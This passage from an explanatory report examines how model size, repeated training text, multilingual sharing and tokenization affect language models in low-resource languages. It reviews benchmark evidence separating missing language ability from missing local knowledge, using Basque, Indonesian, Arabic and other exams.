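A drop of 0.10 in loss means that the model gives the right next token about 10% more probability on average, and a drop of 0.40 means about 50% more. Increasing model size lowers loss more than adding text when a language has 2 trillion tokens, but with 4 billion tokens, adding text lowers it four times as much as increasing size.

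Increasing model size lowers the loss by the same amount in both rows because the formula adds the two terms. So when text is scarce, the formula predicts that size helps less only in relative terms, with size removing about 10% of the avoidable loss at 4 billion tokens and 30% at 2 trillion.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The constants come from training on mostly English text, with models up to about 16B parameters and between 5 and 500 billion tokens, so both rows are extrapolations. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and got clearly different constants, including α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, the drops at 4 billion tokens are 0.10 from size and 0.36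 from text, so the conclusion still holds. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws and warns that differences in set-up and fitting can lead to quite different conclusions.

Constants fitted to a language with little text also suggest that more text helps more than a larger model. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula of this kind to Swahili, for which their collection held 770 million tokens, or 0.03% as much as for English. By their constants, going from 1B to 10B parameters lowers the loss by about 0.13, while ten times the text lowers it by about 0.55. But their fit also puts E at zero for Swahili, which would mean that a large enough model could predict Swahili perfectly, so the fit can't be right far beyond the data.

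The worked example also leaves out what a model learns from other languages. It describes a model trained from scratch on one language, whereas Latxa started from Llama 2.

### Repeating scarce text

A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested how much this helps by training over 400 models of up to 9B parameters on English web text, with up to 1,500 passes over it. They replaced D in the scaling formula with an effective amount of text:

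effective text = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The first repetitions count almost fully, and later ones count for less and less.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent in passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 21 | 12.0 |
| unlimited | 16 |

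The formula matches measured losses when the model makes only a few passes over the text. An 8.7B model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with only 0.5% higher loss than one that read 178 billion tokens once. The formula overestimates the benefit of many passes. With 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training.

Training Latxa twice on its Basque text was therefore nearly as good as training it once on twice as much text. XGLM was trained on its 105 million tokens of Basque about 21 times. By the formula, that was worth roughly 1.3 billion fresh tokens, and more repetition could not have raised it above 1.7 billion.

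Extra parameters lose value as repeated text does, but faster. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate the model size that suits a given amount of distinct text, and count each additional parameter beyond that size for less than the one before. For 100 million tokens, which they compare to the filtered web text available in Basque or Slovenian, the suitable size is only about 7 million parameters. Under their estimate, the effective size can never exceed about 16 times that, or about 110 million parameters, however large the model is.

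This version of the law does predict that size helps less when text is scarce. In proportion, 4 billion tokens would suit a model of about 280 million parameters, and the effective size would stay below about 4.6 billion however large the model was. Going from 7B to 70B parameters would then lower the loss by at most about 0.02, rather than 0.10. The simple formula probably overstates the value of size in such cases. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, had much higher losses than it predicted. A 70B model trained on 4 billion tokens has about 0.06 tokens per parameter.

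A language with little text can still benefit from a larger model. With 100 million tokens, the lowest loss came from models with 20 to 60 times the suitable number of parameters, trained for 20 to 60 passes. This loss was less than half that of a 7-million-parameter model trained for one pass, but reaching it took about 7,000 times as much computation. Even larger models and longer training eventually made the loss worse.

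With still less text, extra size stops helping at much smaller model sizes. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained separate models for 252 languages at 4.6, 11.6 and 29.5 million parameters. The three sizes performed about equally well with 1 million tokens of text, and the larger models did better only when they had more.

### Lower loss without better exam scores

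Loss can fall without a matching rise in exam accuracy, because loss averages over every token and only a few tokens carry the facts an exam tests. Suppose one token in a 100-token passage carries such a fact. If a model raises its probability for that token from 5% to 50%, its average loss falls by only 0.023. If it instead makes each of the other 99 tokens 1.1 times as probable, its average loss falls by 0.094, but it is no more likely to produce the fact. Better spelling, grammar and stock phrases can lower the loss a great deal in this way. The adapted Tajik model that predicted text better than a larger model but was worse at comprehension may be an example.

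Increasing model size and adding Basque text raised Llama 2's exam scores much more together than separately, even though the scaling formula adds their effects on loss. Right-or-wrong marking may also explain this difference.

In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) measured both loss and accuracy in small models trained on plenty of English and a little German. As model size increased from 345M to 1.3B parameters, perplexity on German text fell from 23.3 to 16.6. This is a 0.34 drop in loss, over three times what the formula predicts for going from 7B to 70B. Yet accuracy on Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam, rose only from 27.1% to 27.5%, where chance is 25%. The same models gained 4 points on a set of easier tests, so how much a lower loss improves accuracy depends heavily on the test.

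Accuracy can rise while prediction gets worse. One change to the training text worsened the 1.3B model's perplexity in French from 8.9 to 9.4 but raised its average accuracy on the easier tests from 44.5% to 45.2%.

### The curse of multilinguality

The models in the Indonesian and Arabic studies use the same parameters for dozens of languages. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the effects of this sharing in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, where they trained XLM-R, a model for 100 languages. When they kept the model size fixed, adding languages at first improved results in low-resource languages, but after a certain point it made results worse overall. They called this trade-off the curse of multilinguality and found that making the model larger reduced it.

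If the curse comes from a shortage of parameters, size should help a multilingual model in a way that it doesn't help a monolingual one. Earlier work had suggested another cause, that a vocabulary shared by many languages splits text in each of them into poor tokens. To control for this, Chang and colleagues always used the same tokenizer for a given target language. They trained 8,454 multilingual models of up to 45 million parameters, each on one target language and ten added ones. They expressed the effect of the added languages as the amount of target-language text that would have made the same difference.

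| Text in the target language | Effect of adding 1 billion tokens in ten similar languages |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | like having about 22% more text |
| 1 billion tokens | like losing about 63% of the text |

Poor tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the curse appeared without it, and limited capacity is a better one. In the smallest models, adding a billion tokens of other languages to a billion of the target language hurt performance in that language as much as removing 88% of its text, compared with 63% in the largest. Chang and colleagues conclude that massively multilingual training may not be the best choice for any of the languages involved. But their models have less than a hundredth of the parameters of BLOOMZ 7.1B, and larger models are less likely to run out of capacity, so the conclusion may not hold at that size, as they partly acknowledge.

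### Scaling laws for many languages

Later studies tried to put the cost of sharing a model into a formula. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained more than 100 models of 85M to 1.2B parameters on 23 languages. They predict the loss for a group of related languages rather than for a single language:

loss of group i = (E_i + A_i/N^α_i + B_i/D^β_i) × p_i^(−γ_i)

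D is now the total training text across all languages, and p is the group's share of it. The exponent γ measures how much the group's loss rises as its share shrinks. Halving the share multiplies the loss by 2^γ, an increase of about 5% for the Germanic languages (γ = 0.068) and 9.5% for the Indic group (γ = 0.131).

The formula assumes that only a group's own share of the mixture matters, not what fills the rest. He and colleagues tested this by holding the Romance languages at a fixed share and varying the balance between Germanic and Slavic, and the Romance loss hardly changed. But when they split the languages of India between two groups, more text in one group lowered the loss of the other, so the languages benefited from each other's text.

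They also found that γ stays the same at every model size. If so, a larger model predicts every language better, but a small share still raises a language's loss by the same percentage. This seems to conflict with the finding that the curse is weaker in larger models. Part of the conflict may arise because γ doesn't isolate the effect of share. When total text is fixed, a smaller share also means less text in the language. The formula also can't hold in the limit, because it predicts a higher loss for a group with a smaller share even with unlimited text and parameters.

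*ShapleyLaw* (2026) criticises the approach for making no predictions for individual languages and for assuming that languages help each other only within the same language family. The approach would therefore give little guidance to a developer interested only in Indonesian or Basque.

The ATLAS study by Longpre and colleagues deals with both problems and is much larger, with 774 training runs and models from 10M to 8B parameters. Its law replaces D with a weighted sum of the text in the target language, the text in a few selected languages and all other text. The weights show how much a token of each helps the target language, and the law discounts repeated text. Longpre and colleagues fitted several laws without the largest models, then used them to predict those models' losses. Their own law explained 89% of the variation, while the law of He and colleagues did worse than guessing the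 average, which is a reason to doubt that its constant γ holds for larger models.

A second formula in ATLAS covers the number of languages, K, when each gets the same amount of text:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

L∞ corresponds to E, and D is the amount of text in one language. The fitted φ is positive (0.11), which means that more languages require more parameters. The fitted ψ is negative (−0.04), which means that each language needs less text of its own because the others help. To serve r times as many languages at the same loss with the least computation, a developer must increase the parameters by a factor of r^(φ/α) and the total text by a factor of r^(1 + ψ/β).

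Under this rule, covering four times as many languages takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, or 32% less text per language. Extending the rule from one language to BLOOM's 46 gives about 2.5 times the parameters, so a 7.1B model would do roughly as well in each language as a single-language model of 2.8B. By this estimate the curse is fairly mild, because offsetting it takes less than three times the parameters, while the amounts of text available in different languages differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

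BLOOM doesn't meet the formula's conditions, though, because its training text is far from evenly divided among languages. The formula also ignores repetition, which a developer could hardly avoid when giving Basque as much training as English. For a language with very little text, a developer may have the money for a larger model, but the text needed to train it may not exist.

Longpre and colleagues also compared training a model from scratch on one language with continuing to train a multilingual model on that language. At 2B parameters, starting from the multilingual model gave better results until the further training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Their collection held only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, far below that range, so for most languages a developer would do better to adapt an existing model, as the Latxa team did.

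### Help from related languages

Related languages help more than unrelated ones when text is very scarce. In the best case that Chang and colleagues found, a model had 1 million tokens in its target language, and they added 100 million tokens from ten other languages. Adding similar languages helped as much as 33% more text in the target language would have, while adding dissimilar languages helped as much as 22% more. The 100 million tokens of similar languages were therefore only as useful as 330,000 additional tokens of the target language.

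When text is plentiful, adding a second language tends to hinder learning. Longpre and colleagues trained 2B models on two languages in equal parts and counted the tokens each model needed to match a single-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. They averaged the results across all pairs, including many that they estimated from other runs. Taken at face value, the scores mean that a model needed about 12% more text in the target language than it would have alone if the two languages shared a script, and about 20% more if they did not. Closely related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese did help each other, and larger models suffered less from badly matched pairs.

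The two studies disagree about what makes one language help another. Chang and colleagues found that similar sentence structure explained 24.2% of the variation in results, and adding shared vocabulary and geographic closeness raised this only to 26.4%. Longpre and colleagues found that a shared script mattered more than a shared family, and they suggest that shared word pieces are one of the main ways transfer happens. The studies may differ because one had 1 million tokens of the target language and the other had billions. Languages that share a script also tend to share other things, so the causes are hard to separate.

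Across all language pairs, how much one language helped the other was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (a correlation of −0.11). English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gained less from them. Urdu and Pashto appeared to do badly with every partner, but their scores are estimates from a statistical model fitted mainly to languages with far more text.

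### Words split into many tokens

A tokenizer built mostly from English text cuts words in other languages into more pieces. In Latxa's Basque collection, Llama 2's tokenizer produced about 3.4 tokens per word, while an English word usually takes between one and two. Some of the difference arises because Basque adds many endings to its words, so each word carries more meaning.

Because of this splitting, 4 billion tokens of Basque contain less text than 4 billion tokens of English. The scaling formula counts tokens, so it overstates how much text the language has. Training on a given passage also takes more computation, and fewer solved exam questions fit into a prompt.

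A larger vocabulary reduces the splitting but takes more parameters. Chang and colleagues calculated that giving each of their 252 languages its own 32,000 entries would take about 1 billion parameters for the vocabulary alone, even with the smallest entries they considered. Longpre and colleagues compared 64,000-entry vocabularies built for a single language with one of the same size built for many. Models with the multilingual vocabulary needed more computation to reach the same loss, even when they trained on only one language, and the effect was largest for English.

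### Moving knowledge from English

If a model can learn facts in English and use them in another language, a shortage of text in that language may hold back its exam scores less than its loss. Sedova and colleagues tested this with about 345 million tokens of German. They trained models on the German text alone, on a mixture with 97.5% English, and on the same mixture with many of the English words replaced by German ones from a dictionary. The replacements ignored grammar, so a recipe might begin "Kombinieren der Lamm mit der Zwiebel mixture". For comparison, they trained models on as much German as training required.

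The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of science, common sense and reading, translated from English into German. Guessing would score about 29%.

| Training text | 137M | 345M | 760M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce German | 34.9 | 36.9 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Scarce German and English | 33.8 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 43.5 |
| Scarce German and English with swapped words | 34.0 | 39.7 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
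| Ample German | 33.6 | 39.6 | 41.8 | 45.3 |

When trained only on a small amount of German text, larger models did no better than smaller ones. With English text added, the average score rose by almost 10 points between 137M and 1.3B parameters, nearly as much as with ample German text. So on these tests, size helped even when German text was scarce, as long as the model had enough text in some language to learn from.

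The larger models also trained for longer, so the rows don't isolate the effect of size. The 1.3B model trained for ten times as many steps as the 137M model. When trained on scarce German alone, it must have gone through the same text about 300 times, far beyond the point where repetition helps. This may be one reason it did no better than smaller models. Comparing rows at a given size is fairer.

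English text helped much less with Hindi than with German. When models trained on scarce text in the target language plus unaltered English, going from 345M to 1.3B parameters added 3.9 points in German but only 0.7 in Hindi on the four tests with enough questions in both languages. This fits the evidence on which languages help each other, since Hindi uses a different script from English and is only distantly related to it.

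Swapping words raised the scores of 1.3B models by about a point in all four languages where Sedova and colleagues tried it (German, French, Chinese and Hindi). They report that the benefit grows with model size, but in German, French and Hindi it was larger at 760M than at 1.3B. The swaps also lowered the 1.3B models' English scores by between 1.3 and 3.5 points. Limiting the swaps to scientific text, about 4.5% of the English data, kept most of the gain and nearly all of the English performance. But swapping words everywhere except in scientific text improved the German science scores just as much. Training on German words in many English contexts seems to help, whether or not those contexts contain the facts in the test.

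The results were weaker in languages that actually have little text. At 1.3B, compared with adding ordinary English, swapping words throughout the English text changed the average by +0.7 points in Yoruba, 0.0 in Swahili, −0.5 in Amharic and −1.2 in Igbo. Limiting the swaps to scientific text raised the Swahili score by 1.6 points but lowered the other three. In Amharic, the model trained without any English did best. One likely problem is the size of the dictionaries. The German one had 48,195 entries and the Swahili one 4,197, and when Sedova and colleagues cut the German dictionary to a similar size, much of its benefit disappeared.

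## When a large model fails, does it lack the language or the local knowledge?

Stronger models mostly lack the local knowledge, though weaker ones often also lack the language. The clearest evidence comes from a set of quiz questions in both Basque and English. On general questions, Llama 2 70B scored 23 points lower in Basque than in English, while Llama 3 70B scored less than 3 points lower. But even in English, both models scored at least 25 points lower on questions about the Basque Country than on general ones.

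### Local subjects in the Indonesian exams

Larger BLOOMZ models did better than smaller ones at Indonesian, but no better at the nine IndoMMLU subjects on local languages and cultures. The table gives accuracy in percent under first-token scoring.

| Model | Indonesian language | Local languages and cultures |
|---|---|---|
| *Chance* | *24.4* | *26.6* |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 42.8 | 29.4 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 46.7 | 29.8 |
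| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 49.1 | 28.2 |
| mT0 3.7B | 47.8 | 35.7 |
| mT0 13B | 52.6 | 39.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.2 | 39.3 |

The local scores have a standard error of about one point, so BLOOMZ's drop between 1.7B and 7.1B is probably noise, and the 7.1B model's score is hard to tell apart from guessing. Under full-answer scoring, BLOOMZ scores 28.1% on these subjects at both sizes, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the lack of progress.

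mT0 at 13B matches GPT-3.5 on the local subjects while trailing it by almost 10 points in Indonesian. Koto and colleagues found that mT0 was about 10 points ahead in Javanese and Sundanese, while GPT-3.5 did better in Dayak Ngaju, Banjarese and Minangkabau culture. Javanese and Sundanese are both among mT0's pretraining languages, so exposure to the language probably explains its lead there. BLOOM's 46 languages include neither.

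In most of these subjects, a wrong answer could have either cause. A model may fail a question in Javanese about Javanese poetry because it can't read the question or because it has never come across the poem. Minangkabau culture is a more informative test because schools in West Sumatra teach and examine it in Indonesian. On the primary-school questions, GPT-3.5 scored 38.0% in Minangkabau culture, compared with 74.7% in Indonesian language and 73.9% in art.

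GPT-3.5 scored about 41% in Minangkabau culture and averaged 39% in the other eight local subjects, with the school levels pooled. Having the Minangkabau questions in Indonesian seems to have helped it very little, although the Minangkabau score has a standard error of 3.5 points and the subjects may differ in difficulty. Koto and colleagues conclude that the models lack cultural knowledge.

The question about *anak pisang* and *induak bako* requires local knowledge of Minangkabau kinship. The Minangkabau trace descent through the mother, so a child belongs to the mother's clan and the father's sisters belong to a different one. Those aunts are the child's *induak bako*, and the child is their *anak pisang*. The right answer is therefore the relationship between a paternal aunt and her brother's child.

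To find the answer, a model has to read the Indonesian sentence, recognise two Minangkabau kinship terms, and know that they name the two sides of one relationship. Good Indonesian is enough only for reading the sentence, and it may even mislead the model, since *anak pisang* literally means "banana child" in Indonesian. But a model could also have learned the two terms as vocabulary from ordinary Minangkabau text. So the low scores in this subject suggest missing cultural knowledge but don't entirely rule out missing vocabulary.

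### Accuracy by country on the Arabic exams

All the ArabicMMLU questions are in Modern Standard Arabic, so differences in accuracy between countries might seem to reflect local knowledge. Koto and colleagues compared countries on subjects likely to have local content, such as history, geography, civics, law and driving tests. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Country | Questions | BLOOMZ 7.1B | AceGPT-chat 13B | Jais-chat 30B |
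|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 2,532 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Egypt | 830 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 |
| Morocco | 314 | 25.9 | 52.7 | 33.1 |
| Lebanon | 239 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| Palestine | 152 | 42.1 | 52.6 | 63.8 |
| UAE | 128 | 29.7 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| Kuwait | 111 | 44.1 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 37 | 32.4 | 54.1 | 56.8 |

The Moroccan questions and the law questions are the same set, so BLOOMZ's score of 25.9% on them could reflect weak knowledge of Morocco, weak knowledge of law, or trouble with legal wording. Jais-chat's low score is unlikely to come from a lack of Arabic, because Jais-chat beats AceGPT-chat in every other country yet trails it by almost 20 points on these questions.

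Judging by the question counts, the questions from Lebanon, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all come from driving tests, which makes these four countries easier to compare. Jais-chat scored 21 points higher on the Lebanese questions than on the Emirati ones, a difference of about four standard errors. The gap may reflect better knowledge of Lebanese road rules, but the Lebanese test may also be easier or have fewer options per question. The table is therefore weak evidence about knowledge of particular countries.

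### GPT-4 on two Arabic exams

GPT-4 scored 72.5% on ArabicMMLU and 80% on a translated MMLU. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to about 61% and 73%, which widens the gap. Koto and colleagues suggested that local content was the reason.

Science has the least local content, yet it was GPT-4's weakest group, at 70.2%, compared with 73.2% in the humanities and 79.5% on driving tests. GPT-4 scored only 59.6% in high-school biology. This suggests that local content is not the main reason for the gap. It may still lower some scores, but general difficulty and faulty answer keys probably account for much of the gap.

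Memorised questions could distort the comparison in either direction. If GPT-4 had memorised some of ArabicMMLU, which Koto and colleagues can't rule out, its score there would be too high and the true gap larger than it looks. But MMLU had also been public for years when OpenAI released GPT-4, and memorised English questions might help with their Arabic translations, which would raise the 80% and make the gap look larger than it is. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

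### Translating the question first

One way to test for a language problem is to translate the question into English and see whether the model does better. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023), by some of the researchers who later built Latxa, introduced self-translate, in which the model translates each question into English, guided by four example translations, and then answers its own translation. The method uses no extra training or outside translation system, so any gain comes from abilities the model already had but didn't use when given the original.

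The researchers used five tasks: choosing the ending of a story, picking a cause or effect, judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and school arithmetic. None of them tests local knowledge, so they work well for isolating the language problem. The table gives average accuracy across the five tasks in languages other than English. The external translations come from NLLB, a 3.3B-parameter translation model from Meta.

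| Model | Size | Original language | Own translation | Gain | External translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 564M | 39.6 | 39.9 | 0.3 | 43.2 |
| | 1.7B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 0.6 | 44.8 |
| | 2.9B | 42.4 | 44.3 | 1.9 | 46.9 |
| | 7.5B | 43.4 | 45.9 | 2.5 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA 1 | 7B | 40.6 | 43.4 | 2.8 | 50.7 |
| | 13B | 40.1 | 42.3 | 2.2 | 48.9 |
| | 33B | 43.1 | 46.6 | 3.5 | 54.2 |

The benefit of self-translation grows with model size for both XGLM and BLOOM. BLOOM's gain rises from 0.1 points at 560M to 2.6 at 7.1B. This is probably partly because larger models translate better. The BLEU score of XGLM's translations rose from 9.5 to 30.3 between its smallest and largest models. LLaMA 13B breaks the pattern, partly because it scored close to chance on the inference task even in English, so its problem on that task was the format, not the language.

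External translation helps LLaMA much more than XGLM, as expected of a model that is strong in English and weak in most other languages. The clearest example is LLaMA 33B on the story task, where it scored 78.2% on the English stories, against 50% for chance.

| Language | Original | Own translation | External translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 70.8 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| Indonesian | 59.2 | 62.6 | 69.3 |
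| Arabic | 50.9 | 56.4 | 70.0 |
| Basque | 51.4 | 48.8 | 66.6 |

In Arabic, LLaMA scored close to chance until it translated the stories, so its direct answers understated its Arabic. In Basque, its own translations didn't help, presumably because it could hardly read the originals. With good translations it scored 15 points higher, so it could follow the stories but lacked Basque.

### The same quiz in Basque and English

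Testing local and general questions in both Basque and English separates the two causes more directly. *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 quiz questions in Basque, about half on the Basque Country and half on general topics. One local question asks where Julian Retegi, a champion of Basque pelota, was born, and one general question asks who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Professional translators then produced an English version.

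Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 33.3%. In the table, "language loss" is how much lower the model scores on general questions in Basque than in English. "Local loss" is how much lower it scores on local questions than on general ones, both in English.

| Model | General, English | General, Basque | Local, English | Local, Basque | Language loss | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
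| Llama 2 7B | 64.3 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 34.9 | 27.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.7 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 37.4 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Latxa 7B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Latxa 70B | 73.6 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 63.1 | 50.4 | 42.6 | 13.5 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.7 | 82.2 | 59.6 | 57.4 | 2.6 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 89.2 | 72.2 | 69.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |

Llama 2 70B had trouble with both the Basque language and Basque topics, while Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo had little trouble with the language but a great deal with the topics. Increasing Llama 2's size tenfold added 13 points on general questions in English but only 8 on local ones. Llama 3 gained about equally on both as its size increased. Etxaniz and colleagues suggest that strong models have fewer general questions left to get right, so they have more room to improve on local ones.

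Latxa's results suggest that missing knowledge is a large part of why models do worse on local questions. Training Llama 2 70B on Basque text raised its score on local questions in English by 13.5 points and lowered its score on general ones by 4.1. The 7B model gained less on local questions (6.2 points) and lost more on general ones (11.1 points). The local questions could also be harder than the general ones, but there are no human scores to check this against.

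The improvement in English shows that a model can learn facts from Basque text and use them in another language. Etxaniz and colleagues describe it as the first solid evidence of knowledge moving from a low-resource language to a high-resource one. The transfer was incomplete, since at all three sizes Latxa still did slightly better when local questions were asked in Basque and general questions in English. Even in Basque, Latxa 70B scored lower on questions about the Basque Country than GPT-4 Turbo, which it had beaten on the language certificate exam.

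Translation can't supply facts a model never learned. When NLLB translated the Basque questions into English, Llama 2 70B gained 16.8 points on general questions but only 5.3 on local ones. Latxa 70B lost 6.8 points on general questions and 18.6 on local ones, possibly because machine translation garbles local names and terms. So studies that tested translation only on general topics probably overstated how much it helps.

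Some of the missing facts are hard to find online. Etxaniz and colleagues looked at 50 local questions that both GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had answered wrongly, and could not find the right answer to 16 of them by searching the web.

### Cultural knowledge in a translated exam

MMLU also tests a lot of local knowledge, mostly about the United States. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked reviewers to label 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject. They counted a question as culturally specific if at least half of its reviewers thought that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and 28% of the questions met this standard. Among those tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three quarters of the Western questions concerned the United States.

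A high score on the Swahili version of these questions therefore mostly shows that a model can apply its knowledge of America to questions written in Swahili. It doesn't show that the model has any knowledge of East Africa.

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models on versions of the exam in 42 languages. The table gives the open models' average accuracy in percent.

| Model size | General questions | Culturally specific questions |
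|---|---|---|
| 7B to 12B | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| 27B to 34B | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| 70B and above | 61.6 | 66.8 |

The models did better on the culturally specific questions, probably because the two kinds of question cover different subjects. Science and mathematics make up 45% of the general questions but only 3% of the culturally specific ones, over half of which come from the humanities. In a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, the models did better on the general questions.

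Model rankings also depend on the kind of question. On the general questions, an average of 3.4 models per language ranked differently than on the full set of 2,850 questions, moving 3.7 places in total. On the culturally specific questions, 5.7 models changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. Qwen2.5 7B dropped three places in French, German and Spanish, while the Aya Expanse and Command R models from Cohere, whose research lab led the study, tended to rise.

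Singh and colleagues take the larger ranking changes on culturally specific questions as a sign that these questions distort rankings, but part of the difference comes from the sizes of the two sets. General questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking would resemble the overall one even if culture made no difference. The culturally specific set is less than half as large as the general one, which makes its scores noisier. A fairer test would compare each set with random samples of the same size.

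Machine-translated tests may also overstate how well a model knows a language. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models had learned their Yoruba largely from machine translations.

### Facts known in only one language

A model may know a fact and still fail to recall it when the question comes in another language. To measure this, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLeKTic* from topics that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, such as Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions with the help of Google's Gemini, had people check them, and translated each into the other 11 languages. Models had to write the answer from memory.

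The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the language being tested. The transfer score counts only the facts that the model knows in the article's language. The two are linked by a simple equation:

overall score = share of facts known in the article's language × transfer score

Dividing the overall score by the transfer score therefore gives the share known, which is the first column of figures in this table.

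| Model | Known in the article's language | Transfer score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 67.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 40.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 23.5 | 2.8 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9 | 17.2 | 1.6 |

The small open models could recall few of the facts in any language, and they could use fewer than half of those in the other languages. Even their low transfer scores are inflated, because the article's own language seems to count as one of the twelve, in which case a model that transferred nothing would still score 8.3%.

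Goldman and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B. The overall score rose with almost every increase in size. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14B, then by only about 7 points from 14B to 72B. The researchers conclude that beyond 14B, larger models do better mostly because they store more facts, not because they transfer facts better between languages.

Transfer still improves by 7 points over that range, or about 3 per doubling, so saying that it levels off is slightly too strong. The larger models are also graded on more facts, and the additional ones are probably more obscure and harder to recall in another language, so transfer of the same facts may have improved by more than the scores show.

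How well a model transfers facts between languages depends heavily on script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts easily between languages written in Latin letters, including Indonesian, which did as well as the European languages despite being unrelated to them. It transferred only 23.5% of the facts it could recall from Portuguese to Japanese.

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% overall without hints and 35.3% when told it could use knowledge from other languages. Naming the right language raised the score to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. When the prompt included the passage itself, in its original language, the score reached 94.3%. So the model could read the passage and answer in another language, but often couldn't recall the fact from memory.

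Small open models have trouble answering questions even when the text they are given contains the answer. In October 2026, *Where's Waldo?* by Ki, Zhang and colleagues gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English article contained the answer. The facts were too recent for the models to have learned in training, and the researchers dropped any question that a model could answer without the articles.

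Open models with 8B parameters did much worse when the question was in English than when it was in the language of the article containing the answer. The difference was 12.1 points for Qwen3, 15.9 for Llama 3.1 and 18.2 for Aya Expanse, even though it was designed for multilingual use. The closed models showed little or no difference. They may well be much larger, but their developers also train them differently, so this result doesn't show that size solves the problem.

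The closed models were less reliable when the articles disagreed. Ki and colleagues changed the English article to give a different answer, such as another date or name. The models then tended to follow the article in the language of the question, so people asking the same thing in different languages could get different answers.

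## Does the gap between languages narrow as models grow?

The gap narrows for languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Hindi, Swahili and Estonian, which often gain more from extra parameters than English does. For languages with the least text, the evidence is mixed. On an exam in 16 African languages, the gap with English widened as models grew, while on a newer and harder exam the result depended on the model family. Training a model to reason before it answers has sometimes closed as much of the gap as a large increase in size.

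### Two ways to measure the gap

On a parallel exam, which has the same questions in every language, the gap in points is the English score minus the score in the other language. The ratio is the score in the other language divided by the English score. As models grow, the gap in points can widen even while the ratio moves closer to 1.

Suppose that the odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong answer) are always four times as high in English as in some other language, whatever the size of the model. By that measure, the disadvantage never changes. These invented scores follow from it, on an exam where guessing is impossible:

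| Model | English | Other language | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.0 | 5.9 | 14.1 | 0.29 |
| Medium | 60.0 | 27.3 | 32.7 | 0.45 |
| Large | 96.0 | 85.7 | 10.3 | 0.89 |

The gap in points more than doubles from the small model to the medium one, even though the ratio improves. The gap then shrinks by two thirds from the medium model to the large one, but only because English scores have almost no room left to rise. A gap that widens and then narrows therefore does not prove that models got worse and then better at performing equally well across languages.

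Guessing distorts the ratio further. A model that knows nothing scores 25% in every language on a four-option exam, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. Subtracting chance from both scores fixes this:

corrected ratio = (score in other language − chance) / (English score − chance)

### African languages in 2024

Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) created the AfriMMLU exam in *IrokoBench* by having professional translators put 500 MMLU questions into French and 16 African languages. They took 100 questions from each of five subjects that they considered free of cultural bias and simple enough to translate: elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and "global facts". The amount of text available varies widely between languages. One large web collection holds about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili, 630 of Hausa, 239 of Yoruba and 5 of Wolof, compared with 9 million megabytes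 of English.

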